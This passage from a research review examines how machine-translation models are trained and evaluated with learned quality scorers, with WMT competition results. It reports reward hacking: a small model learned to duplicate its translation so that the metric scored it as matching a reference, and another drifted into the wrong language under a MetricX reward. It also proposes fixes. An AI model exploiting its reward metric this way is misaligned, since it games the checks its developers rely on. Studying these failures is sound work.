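The last row uses two simple checks. A language identifier rejects candidates in the wrong language, and a length rule accepts only candidates whose length relative to the source falls within the most common half of the ratios in the SFT data. Professional translators compared the LLaMA model trained with these checks against its SFT version, and preferred the SFT version in only 7.5% of cases for English to Chinese and 12.7% for Chinese to English.

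The checks can't detect an invented detail in a sentence of normal length. With a different QE scorer, UniTE, NLLB's BLEURT score on the high-resource languages fell from 61.2 to 61.0 without the checks and to 60.5 with them. He et al. suspect that UniTE was giving high scores to translations with some other kind of error.

### Reward hacking in a hundred languages

Newer scorers have similar flaws. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used MetricX-24 as the reward in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of online reinforcement learning. The model samples eight translations of each sentence, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers that of the rest. The main starting model was LLaMAX3-8B, which covers about a hundred languages, and the training data contained no reference translations.

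MetricX gave low error scores to some obviously bad translations. One task was to translate into Chinese an English sentence about how the doorbell company Ring began. An English paraphrase got an error score of 0.66 out of 25, less than the weight of one minor error. A Japanese translation got 3.59, and a Chinese translation that wrongly said the company had first used doorbells to attract customers got 3.70, both less than the weight of one major error.

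A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, learned to write its translation twice, and by the end of training every output contained two copies. The larger models never did this. When MetricX and xCOMET are given a reference, they take it as input after the translation. Liu and colleagues think the metrics treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first perfectly.

The fix has two parts. An output in the wrong language gets −25, the worst possible reward. For any other output, the reward is

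$$r = -(\text{MetricX error score}) + 20F$$

where $F$ measures how well the words of the source and the translation match. A multilingual model represents each word as a vector, and two words count as a match if each is sufficiently similar to the other in context. $F$ is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the translation's words that have a match in the source, and the share of the source's words that have a match in the translation. Invented content lowers the first and omissions lower the second. Take a ten-word source with nine matched words. A ten-word translation has an $F$ of 0.9 and earns 18 points. A fifteen-word translation with the same nine matches has an $F$ of 0.72 and earns 14.4.

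The table gives results for 1,414 translation directions. In the xCOMET average, every output in the wrong language counts as zero. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that splits text in all languages into word pieces in the same way.

| Reward used to train LLaMAX3-8B | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.7% | 83 | 17.3 | 65.0 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
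| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 13.0 | 71.9 |
| MetricX, language check and word matching | 4.4% | 65 | 19.5 | 71.3 |
| (Human references) | 0% | 62 | – | – |

With MetricX as the only reward, the model almost stopped writing in the requested language. The third row shows a less obvious failure, in which xCOMET rose by about 7 points with the language check, but spBLEU fell by 4 because the model added content. Word matching corrected this but slightly lowered xCOMET.

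The best weight for word matching also depends on the metric. On the validation data, MetricX scores were best with a weight of 0, xCOMET scores with 5 and spBLEU scores with 20. Liu and colleagues used 20, because the training had optimised a learned metric directly.

Native speakers preferred the final model's translations to the original model's in 42% of cases for Azerbaijani to Portuguese, and preferred the original's in 24%. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. The average rating from Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in training, rose from 57 to 67 out of 100.

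### Online training and fixed pairs

Online reinforcement learning gives a model more opportunity to exploit a scorer's errors than training on fixed pairs does. The model keeps generating new text, and when the scorer rates bad text too highly, the model can learn to produce more of it for as long as training lasts. With fixed pairs, the scorer judges only the text that the original models produced.

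*Mending the Holes* compares online training with ordinary SFT of LLaMAX3-8B on the best of 32 samples for each source, chosen by the same reward. SFT achieved 70% of the online method's gain on spBLEU but only 36% of its gains on xCOMET and MetricX. The advantage of online training was therefore proportionally much larger on the learned metrics than on spBLEU. Some of this extra gain may be real improvement that spBLEU doesn't register, but it would also be expected if the model were learning the scorer's biases.

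A scorer can also fail during online training because the model's output moves away from the text the scorer was trained on. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for video subtitles to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from those of Qwen2.5-7B, the model they wanted to improve. The reward model was right 99.5% of the time, probably because the two systems write differently. During GRPO training, the reward kept rising, but GPT-4o's ratings of the translations rose and then fell, and some translations contained text that was not in the source. The resulting model was worse than one trained with SFT on the same sources.

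Li, Yu and colleagues address this problem by alternating between training the reward model on the translation model's latest outputs and training the translation model against the updated reward model. They also train the reward model to predict BLEU, because training was unstable otherwise. Developers who use preference pairs can do something similar by sampling new candidates and checking the scorer on them before each round.

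Online training doesn't always collapse. *M²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with CometKiwi as the only reward to train GemmaX2-9B on translation between English and Chinese, German and Japanese. The model's xCOMET score rose from 87.2 to 89.0, compared with 88.6 after CPO on pairs labelled by CometKiwi. With both methods, the share of source content preserved in the translations, as estimated by a language model, rose from 96.1% to 97.1%. GemmaX2 was already good at these languages, so it may rarely have produced output that CometKiwi scores too highly.

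The scorer misses the same errors in both settings. If it rates a Japanese sentence highly as a Chinese translation, it will also do so when it labels fixed pairs. The number of affected pairs differs, because it depends on how often the candidates contain the error. Uhlig and colleagues' five rounds of DPO, each with new samples, fall somewhere between the two settings.

### Metric interference

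Evaluating a model with the scorer that helped to build it creates a separate problem, which *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls metric interference. The interference is direct when a metric picks the output at test time, as in reranking or MBR selection, and indirect when the metric has influenced training, as it does when it is used to make preference data.

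Every scorer overrates some translations and underrates others. If the scorer had no role in building a system, these errors partly cancel in the system's average score. When the scorer is used to select translations, an overrated translation is more likely to be chosen than an underrated one of the same quality. The chosen translations' scores are therefore too high on average, and a high score becomes weaker evidence of a good translation.

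In Pombal and colleagues' experiments with English-to-Chinese translations by Tower-v2-7B, a translation model, choosing among 20 candidates by MBR with COMET raised COMET from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered BLEU from 44.5 to 40.2. COMET and chrF agreed on which of two individual translations was better more than 70% of the time when one came from the model and the other from a version ten times larger. Agreement fell to about 63% when one was the COMET-selected translation and the other was the model's greedy one, and for about a third of the sources, selection raised COMET and lowered chrF. COMET scores for a system that used COMET selection at WMT 2024 were similarly distorted relative to human scores.

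Evaluating with a different scorer solves the problem only if the two scorers make different errors. Suppose two scorers each have a correlation of 0.34 with quality. If their errors were unrelated, their correlation with each other would be $0.34^2$, or about 0.12. Suppose instead that it is 0.7 (an invented figure). In the normal model used earlier, picking the best of 50 candidates by the first scorer raises its score by 2.25 standard deviations and true quality by 0.76. The second scorer's score rises by $0.7 \times 2.25 = 1.58$, even though it was not used in the selection. With unrelated errors, it would have risen by only 0.26.

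In Pombal and colleagues' data, COMET and BLEURT scores had a correlation of 0.75, although some of that must come from differences between sources. Selecting by BLEURT also inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, but less than selecting by COMET did.

Indirect interference seemed milder. Pombal and colleagues trained four copies of Gemma-2B, one on randomly selected data and the other three on data filtered by different QE scorers. Each scorer gave its best score to the model trained on the data it had filtered, but filtering still beat random selection on most metrics, including BLEU. They expect indirect interference to be weaker generally, but they did not test preference training, which can change a model much more than filtering can.

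### Correcting the score with MintAdjust

Their correction, MintAdjust, estimates what the affected metric would have given a translation if it had not influenced the system. For COMET, it works as follows:

1. Take translations from a system that made no use of COMET, and score them with COMET and several other metrics. The main test used chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
2. Train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict each COMET score from the other scores.
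3. Score the affected system's translations with the other metrics only.
4. Feed these scores to the random forest and use its prediction in place of the COMET score.

If COMET gives a translation 90 but normally gives 86 to translations with similar scores on the other metrics, MintAdjust lowers the score to about 86. The method needs no human ratings.

WMT 2024 was a good test because one entry, Tower-v2, had used COMET for MBR selection. Tower-v2 came first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human judgement. The table shows how well each method compared Tower-v2 with the other systems. A score of 1 means that a metric ranks systems as people do, with the same statistical confidence. The strong systems are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

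| Method | Against all systems | Against strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The improvement is very small. Against all systems, MintAdjust only matched the metric it was correcting, and its lead against the strong ones is based on only 32 comparisons. Using only reference-based metrics and learning from all the other systems raised the all-systems figure to 0.866, but that was the best of 18 configurations. COMET did at least as well as MetricX even though it had been used to choose Tower-v2's outputs, so changing to MetricX would not have helped.

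MintAdjust can remove score inflation specific to one metric, but its predictions will also be too high if the other metrics overrate the same translations. Wrong-language output should be detectable as long as chrF is among the inputs. Omissions in fluent translations are harder to detect when CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX all miss them, because harmless rewording also lowers chrF.

### Penalising unfaithful content

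*M²PO* tries to improve the preference labels. Wang and colleagues tested scorers on a benchmark in which people had marked invented and missing content. CometKiwi's scores correlated at 0.66 with the human annotations for omissions when the test excluded partial omissions, and at 0.54 when it included them. Including them also lowered xCOMET's correlation from 0.73 to 0.62.

One example is a German instruction to recycle only containers that are completely empty. GemmaX2 translated it as "Please submit emptied containers for recycling", which leaves out "only" and "completely". GPT-4o-mini kept "only" but produced the clumsier "Please only contribute emptied containers to recycling." CometKiwi scored GemmaX2's translation 69.4 and GPT-4o-mini's 45.5. MetricX also rated GemmaX2's translation better, so averaging the two scorers would not have changed the order.

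Wang and colleagues therefore use GPT-4o-mini to judge how fully each candidate matches the source, and multiply the candidate's CometKiwi score by 1, 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1 accordingly. The penalty isn't always large enough. In the recycling example, the first translation gets a multiplier of 0.7 and the second gets 1, but the first still scores higher, 48.6 to 45.5. The full method also adds the translation model's average log-probability for each candidate, with a weight that grows during training, because the model tended to give unfaithful translations lower probabilities. This could reverse the order of the two translations, but it could also reinforce the model's existing mistakes.

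Partly wrong candidates tend to land in the middle of the ranking, so pairing only the best with the worst leaves them out. *M²PO* ranks eight candidates, four from GPT-4o-mini and four from the model in training, and pairs the first with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. Pairs with larger gaps get more weight. Each candidate appears in only one pair, so none is chosen in one and rejected in another, as can happen when pairing consecutive candidates, the rule that failed for Yang and colleagues.

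| Training of GemmaX2-9B | Content preserved | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 87.2 |
| CPO with CometKiwi labels | 97.1 | 88.6 |
| *M²PO* | 97.9 | 89.7 |
| *M²PO* without the penalty | 97.0 | 89.3 |
| *M²PO* with one pair per source | 97.4 | 89.2 |

Without the penalty, *M²PO* beat CPO on xCOMET but preserved no more content, so the extra pairs seem to improve content preservation only with the better labels. After CPO, 6.1% of translations preserved 30% to 80% of the content, compared with 3.0% after *M²PO*.

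Human evaluators rated 450 translations from English, including a deliberately large share of difficult cases. They judged 73% of GemmaX2's translations fully faithful before training and 89% after. They did not rate the CPO model, so their ratings confirm the improvement but not how much of it comes from the penalty. Labelling all 160,000 candidates for faithfulness cost about $9.

### Combining unlike scorers

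The best human evidence about ensembles comes from test-time selection. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, sampled 128 translations per source from Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected the best with many different metrics. The table gives averages over 14 language pairs, and a lower MetricX score is better.

| Selection method | MetricX | xCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-XXL | COMET-22 | chrF |
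|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy translation) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| QE version of MetricX | 0.90 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 84.4 | 49.3 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 51.7 |
| xCOMET-XXL with MBR | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 50.4 |

Selecting translations with any one of the three metrics also raised their scores on the other two. However, when raters marked MQM errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs, translations selected by a single metric were no better than greedy ones. This finding doesn't necessarily conflict with Tan and colleagues' reranking results, because their baseline was random samples rather than greedy translations. Kovacs and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people preferred selected translations to greedy ones, so the result may depend on the model and the metric.

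An ensemble that chose the candidate with the best average rank across several metrics did significantly better than greedy translation. The metrics included MetricX, COMET-22, BLEURT and string-matching metrics such as chrF, but not CometKiwi or xCOMET.

The earlier arithmetic helps to explain why unlike scorers are worth combining. Averaging two scorers that each have a correlation of $r$ with quality and $c$ with each other gives a correlation with quality of

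$$r\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+c}}$$

If two scorers each have a correlation of $r = 0.34$ with translation quality, their average has a correlation of 0.37 when the scorers are similar (correlation with each other $c = 0.7$) and 0.45 when their errors are unrelated ($c = 0.12$). Xu and colleagues averaged CometKiwi and xCOMET for their preference data, and those two scorers are probably closer to the similar pair.

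*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) averages the scores of CometKiwi and LaBSE, a model that measures whether two sentences in different languages have the same meaning. The two models' scores had a correlation of only 0.53 on 5,060 translations into four languages. LaBSE should help detect fluent translations that have the wrong meaning. It can't be expected to detect answers in the wrong language, because it is designed to treat equivalent sentences in different languages alike. String-matching metrics do detect such answers, but they also penalise harmless rewording.

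### Language-model judges and held-out scorers

A general-purpose language model can follow an instruction to check for omissions, which a scorer trained on overall ratings can't do. On the benchmark of invented and missing content, GPT-4o-mini's omission labels had a correlation of 0.71 with people's, compared with 0.54 for CometKiwi. But GPT-4o-mini gave the "full match" label to only 54% of the translations that people had marked as free of invented content. Some of the other 46% may have had omissions, but it probably penalized many of the rest wrongly.

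A language model's ratings can also become unreliable when the same model selected the translations it is judging. Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, a language model trained as a judge, to select Chinese-to-English translations. The average rating Prometheus 2 gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. *M²PO* reduces this risk by using GPT-4o-mini to label the training data and Gemini 2.0 Flash to measure how much content the translations preserve. But if both judges overlook the same subtle omission, it will go undetected in both training and testing.

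The same limit applies to any scorer that a developer holds out for evaluation. In He and colleagues' experiment, BLEURT scores revealed a collapse that COMET scores did not, but earlier work cited by both He and colleagues and Pombal and colleagues found that models trained against BLEURT can produce absurd translations that it rates highly. A held-out scorer also becomes less independent with use. He and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep from development-set results, with BLEURT as their main metric, and Liu and colleagues used spBLEU to set the weight on word matching. Both decisions were reasonable, but they favour models that do well on the chosen metric.

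### Fresh human checks

Human evaluation of the trained model's output is the only remedy here that doesn't depend on another automatic score. Human evaluators can catch fluent omissions, overdone style and errors that no developer has thought to look for. The main weakness of human evaluation is that it covers few translation directions. Liu and colleagues had people compare translations in only two directions, although their automatic tests covered 1,414, and He and colleagues did so in two of eight.

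Small samples also miss rare failures. If a model makes an error in one translation out of a thousand, a sample of 400 segments has a 67% chance of not containing it. Automatic checks can cover every output for known problems, such as the wrong language. To find unknown problems, annotators could spend part of their time on translations whose training score rose while chrF fell, since an inflated score is more likely there than in a random sample.

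## Evidence from translation competitions and released systems

The yearly WMT competition tests scorer-guided translation alongside other approaches. Teams translate unseen texts using any methods they like, and both automatic metrics and people rate the results. A system whose high automatic score comes from a scorer's mistakes should rank lower in the human evaluation. But the entries differ in model size, training data and much else, so the rankings don't isolate the effect of a system's preference data.

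### How the competition works

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with 36 teams. The organisers added 24 other systems, mostly general-purpose language models. They could get human ratings for about 18 systems per language pair and chose them with AutoRank, an average of five automatic scores. Three came from learned scorers (MetricX-24, xCOMET and CometKiwi) and two from language models acting as judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A). AutoRank runs from 1 for the best system to the total number of systems for the worst.

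Places in the human evaluation went first to the eight best constrained systems. Constrained systems have at most 20 billion parameters, and their developers must release the weights. The remaining places went to the next best systems, constrained or not. People rated the translations with MQM for two of the 16 language pairs and with ESA for the other 14.

Many entries used scorers. Eleven teams reported MBR selection and nine reported QE. Thirteen entries list preference tuning, but the organisers don't say in their summary whether people or scorers labelled the pairs.

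### Where automatic and human rankings disagreed

Tower-v2, the 2024 entry that selected its translations with COMET, led every automatic ranking but won only eight of the 11 language pairs in the human evaluation, one fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, think this is probably because COMET also contributed to the automatic ranking. Tower-v2 still won more pairs than any other participating team, so it was a strong system even though the automatic ranking overstated its quality.

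The gap between automatic and human rankings was wider in 2025. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, ranked first on AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs. In the human evaluation, it tied for first in two pairs, English to Italian and English to Korean. It came second for English to Russian, with 80.2 points to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.4, and fifth for English to Icelandic, with 63.2 to Gemini's 77.6.

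The organisers suggest that the training signal may explain the difference, because Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers used GRPO with rewards from xCOMET and a DeepSeek-V3 judge. The organisers' table of entries lists SFT and preference tuning instead, so the exact recipe is unclear. The system was still the best constrained entry in 10 language pairs. Nobody rated the model it started from, so the results don't show how much the training improved it.

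Other systems that used scorers moved in both directions. The table compares some of the 18 machine systems that people rated on English-to-Japanese translation.

| System | Preference training or selection | Place by AutoRank | Place by human score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | metric rewards or preference tuning | 1 | 7 | 79.9 |
| In2x | MBR selection | 2 | 12 | 77.8 |
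| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not stated | 3 | 1 | 85.8 |
| Wenyiil | preference tuning, MBR and QE | 5 | 4 | 84.4 |
| Algharb | preference tuning, MBR and QE | 7 | 2 | 85.7 |
| CommandA-WMT | preference tuning, MBR | 8 | 6 | 82.2 |
| UvA-MT | none listed (SFT) | 15 | 8–10 | 79.3 |
| Laniqo | preference tuning, MBR and QE | 18 | 18 | 67.8 |

Algharb and Laniqo list the same three techniques but finished 16 places apart. Algharb builds on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and Laniqo on the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM, which could account for much of the difference. Algharb also ranked higher in the human evaluation than in AutoRank, so using scorers doesn't always inflate a system's automatic rank.

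Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that automatic scores might favour systems that rerank their outputs with QE or MBR. The organisers included language-model judges partly to reduce this bias, but some teams had used that kind of judge as a reward.

The separate scores show why a mix of metrics can still help. For English to Czech, Laniqo had the second-highest xCOMET score of the systems that people rated, but GPT-4.1 gave it the lowest score and people ranked it 17th of 19.

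### Command A before and after tuning

The closest to a controlled comparison is between Cohere's 111-billion-parameter Command A and CommandA-WMT, a preference-tuned version that also used reasoning and MBR selection when translating. People rated both systems in eight language pairs. Lower AutoRank scores are better, and the Korean human scores are MQM points, where 0 is perfect.

| Language pair | Command A: AutoRank | Human | CommandA-WMT: AutoRank | Human |
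|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8 | 76.4 | 3.6 | 82.6 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 | 86.4 | 1.3 | 88.7 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 | 84.0 | 3.9 | 86.3 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 | 73.2 | 2.6 | 75.5 |
| English to Korean | 6.0 | −4.7 | 2.9 | −4.3 |
| English to Maasai | 7.9 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 | 86.8 | 2.1 | 85.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 74.0 | 4.1 | 34.6 |

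The tuned system had a better AutoRank in all eight language pairs and a better human score in six. The gains for Italian and Korean were not statistically significant in the organisers' test, and both systems' Maasai translations were unusable. The tuned system's human score fell slightly but significantly for Czech to German, and by more than half for Egyptian Arabic.

Kocmi and colleagues report that systems asked to translate into Egyptian Arabic tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, which probably explains the drop. The individual automatic scores for Egyptian Arabic and Czech show which metrics detected it.

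| | Arabic: Command A | CommandA-WMT | Czech: Command A | CommandA-WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.533 | 0.621 | 0.609 | 0.645 |
| xCOMET | 0.238 | 0.311 | 0.524 | 0.594 |
| MetricX (errors) | 8.5 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Command A as judge | 75.8 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 80.0 | 75.4 | 82.5 | 86.2 |
| People | 74.0 | 34.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |

For Czech, people and all five metrics rated the tuned system better than the original. For Arabic, people rated the original better, and GPT-4.1 was the only metric that did the same, by a much smaller margin. All three learned scorers rated the tuned system better, even though xCOMET and MetricX compared the translations with a human reference. GPT-4.1's prompt names the target language, which is not specified in CometKiwi's input.

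If scorers like these labelled the preference pairs, training on those pairs could have taught the model to write standard Arabic. MBR selection could have had the same effect if most of the samples were in standard Arabic. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. Prompting could also explain the difference, because the organisers ran the original model with a generic prompt while Cohere ran its own entry.

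### The 2026 rules

AutoRank scores had also determined which systems people would rate. For Egyptian Arabic, 19 systems were left out of the human evaluation on this basis. Human judges gave each of the seven systems that AutoRank ranked highest a score below 35 out of 100. One of the 19 excluded systems could easily have written good Egyptian Arabic.

WMT (2026) therefore stopped using automatic scores to drop weak entries and published no preliminary automatic ranking. Under the new rules, every team's main entry would receive human evaluation unless it was obviously broken. If the number of entries was extremely high, the organisers could also leave out the worst unconstrained systems, but they would keep all constrained ones.

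*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) used simulations on WMT data to test a way of making human evaluation more affordable, in which annotators spend less and less time on systems that are doing badly. In one method, people first rate every system on a few texts, and each later rating goes to a system chosen with probability inversely proportional to its current rank. With ten systems, the leader would get 34% of the later ratings and the last-placed system 3%. In the simulations, this method ordered the top systems more accurately than the same number of ratings spread evenly across all systems.

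The rules may also have helped spread any bias from the previous year, because they recommended the 2025 constrained systems as starting points and named the Hunyuan entry as the best of them. A team that built on the Hunyuan model would have inherited whatever that model had learned from the metric rewards.

### A scorer's choices under human evaluation

One 2026 entry used a scorer to choose between candidates from different systems, much as developers do when they make preference data from pooled candidates. *In the Blind* describes how seven models, several of them given more than one prompt, produced up to 26 candidate translations for each of 3,277 documents. The final selector chose mainly by scores from the QE version of MetricX.

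The team had first compared three scorers with people's ratings of WMT 2025 translations. MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET each ranked only 56% to 58% of pairs in the same order as people did. On the best translation of each paragraph, MetricX's scores correlated at 0.50 with people's, compared with 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. Combining the three worked no better than MetricX alone.

An early version of the selector, which combined the rankings from MetricX and CometKiwi, chose a translation in the wrong language for 145 documents. It chose a Russian translation for 51 of the 198 documents to be translated into Kazakh. The team fixed this by subtracting a penalty that grew with a language identifier's confidence that the text was in the wrong language.

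The finished entry came 13th of 44 systems in the human evaluation, with an average score of 75.8. The result depended heavily on which model supplied the translation. In the table, the MetricX figure is the average for all of a model's candidates, while the human score covers only those the selector chose.

| Model | MetricX errors, all candidates | Human score, chosen candidates |
|---|---|---|
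| TranslateGemma | 4.63 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.06 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.11 | 80.9 |
| HY-MT1.5 | 5.40 | 52.8 |
| Tower-Plus | 9.51 | 63.9 |
| Aya Expanse | 12.53 | 67.1 |
| EuroLLM | 13.03 | 62.6 |

MetricX rated TranslateGemma, an open translation model from Google, the best of the seven, but people rated its chosen translations about 25 points below those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini. The documents were similarly difficult, since Gemini's own competition entry averaged 82.8 on segments where the selector had kept a GPT-5.5 or Gemini translation and 82.5 where it had kept one from an open model. The team estimates that its average would have been about five points higher if it had kept only GPT-5.5 or Gemini translations.

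Metric interference may be part of the explanation. Google also makes MetricX, and *In the Blind* notes that developers may have tuned some of the candidate systems on the same family of metrics used to select among them. Selecting by MetricX would also have favoured translations that the metric overrated.

The competition's instructions may matter as well. In 2026, each source came with instructions, such as a level of formality or a glossary, and annotators marked failures to follow them as errors. TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5 ran with their own prompt templates, so they may never have received these instructions. MetricX also scored the translations without the instructions, so its scores couldn't reflect whether a translation had followed them. A developer who uses a QE scorer to label pairs for a model that must follow instructions would have the same problem.

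### Recipes of other 2026 entries

In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) prompt a language model to refine its work, producing candidate translations one after another. Other language models, rather than a learned scorer, then compare the candidates in pairs, and the one with the most wins becomes the translation. On WMT 2025 data, this worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately.

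*Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that went through further pretraining and SFT, then reinforcement learning, and finally on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own translations and learns from a teacher model's probabilities for them. It was therefore trained with an online reward, whereas UvA-MT makes its selection at translation time. The developers evaluated the model with a language-model judge because the official human results were not yet available. For English to Czech, 94.4% of its translations passed the judge's test of quality, but only 64.0% passed the test of following instructions.

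The human scores in *In the Blind* allow a rough comparison of these systems with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On segments where the selector had kept a GPT-5.5 or Gemini translation, Lumen scored 0.7 points above Gemini, and UvA-MT scored 1.5 points below it. On segments where the selector had kept an open model's translation, both systems scored below Gemini, Lumen by 2.1 points and UvA-MT by 2.9.

Lumen's 14-billion-parameter model comes impressively close to Gemini, but the competition doesn't show which of its training stages was responsible. The entry also checks and repairs the structure of its output after translating. Two other entries at about the same level, Wayfinder and TRIVE, are agent systems, according to the programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page, and Wayfinder combines several models. Strong results in 2026 therefore came from several approaches.

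### How stable the human rankings are

Rankings from human evaluation also depend on how scores are weighted. The *In the Blind* entry came 13th when every segment counted equally and 20th when every document counted equally. It did worst on spoken documents, which are each a single segment and so count for more when documents are weighted equally. Human translations made by correcting machine output rose from eighth to second with the same change.

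System rankings also depend on how the translations are rated. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-examined eight systems that WMT's ESA ratings had separated into only two statistically distinct groups, one containing seven of the systems. New ESA ratings separated them into six groups, and another protocol, RATE, separated them into seven. The order of the systems also changed between protocols. A small difference in WMT rank is therefore weak evidence that one training recipe is better than another.

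Marking only errors can also miss what a translation does well. In 2025, a researcher re-annotated 40 English-to-Serbian documents, marking both errors and passages that were especially natural. GemTrans, an entry trained with SFT and reinforcement learning, had come eighth or ninth in the official ranking, but it had the largest share of idiomatic words of the nine translations, 5.7% compared with 4.2% for the human translation. It also made many grammatical mistakes. The official raters had penalised some other systems heavily for writing Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, sometimes marking every word as an error.

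Even so, human results can correct a badly wrong automatic ranking. In the 2026 human evaluation, translations that people wrote from scratch ranked first whether scores were averaged over segments or documents. The automatic evaluator described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gave these translations an average rank of 13.3, compared with 1.3 for corrected machine translations. If a developer used such an evaluator to label pools that include human references, it would often reject the human translation.
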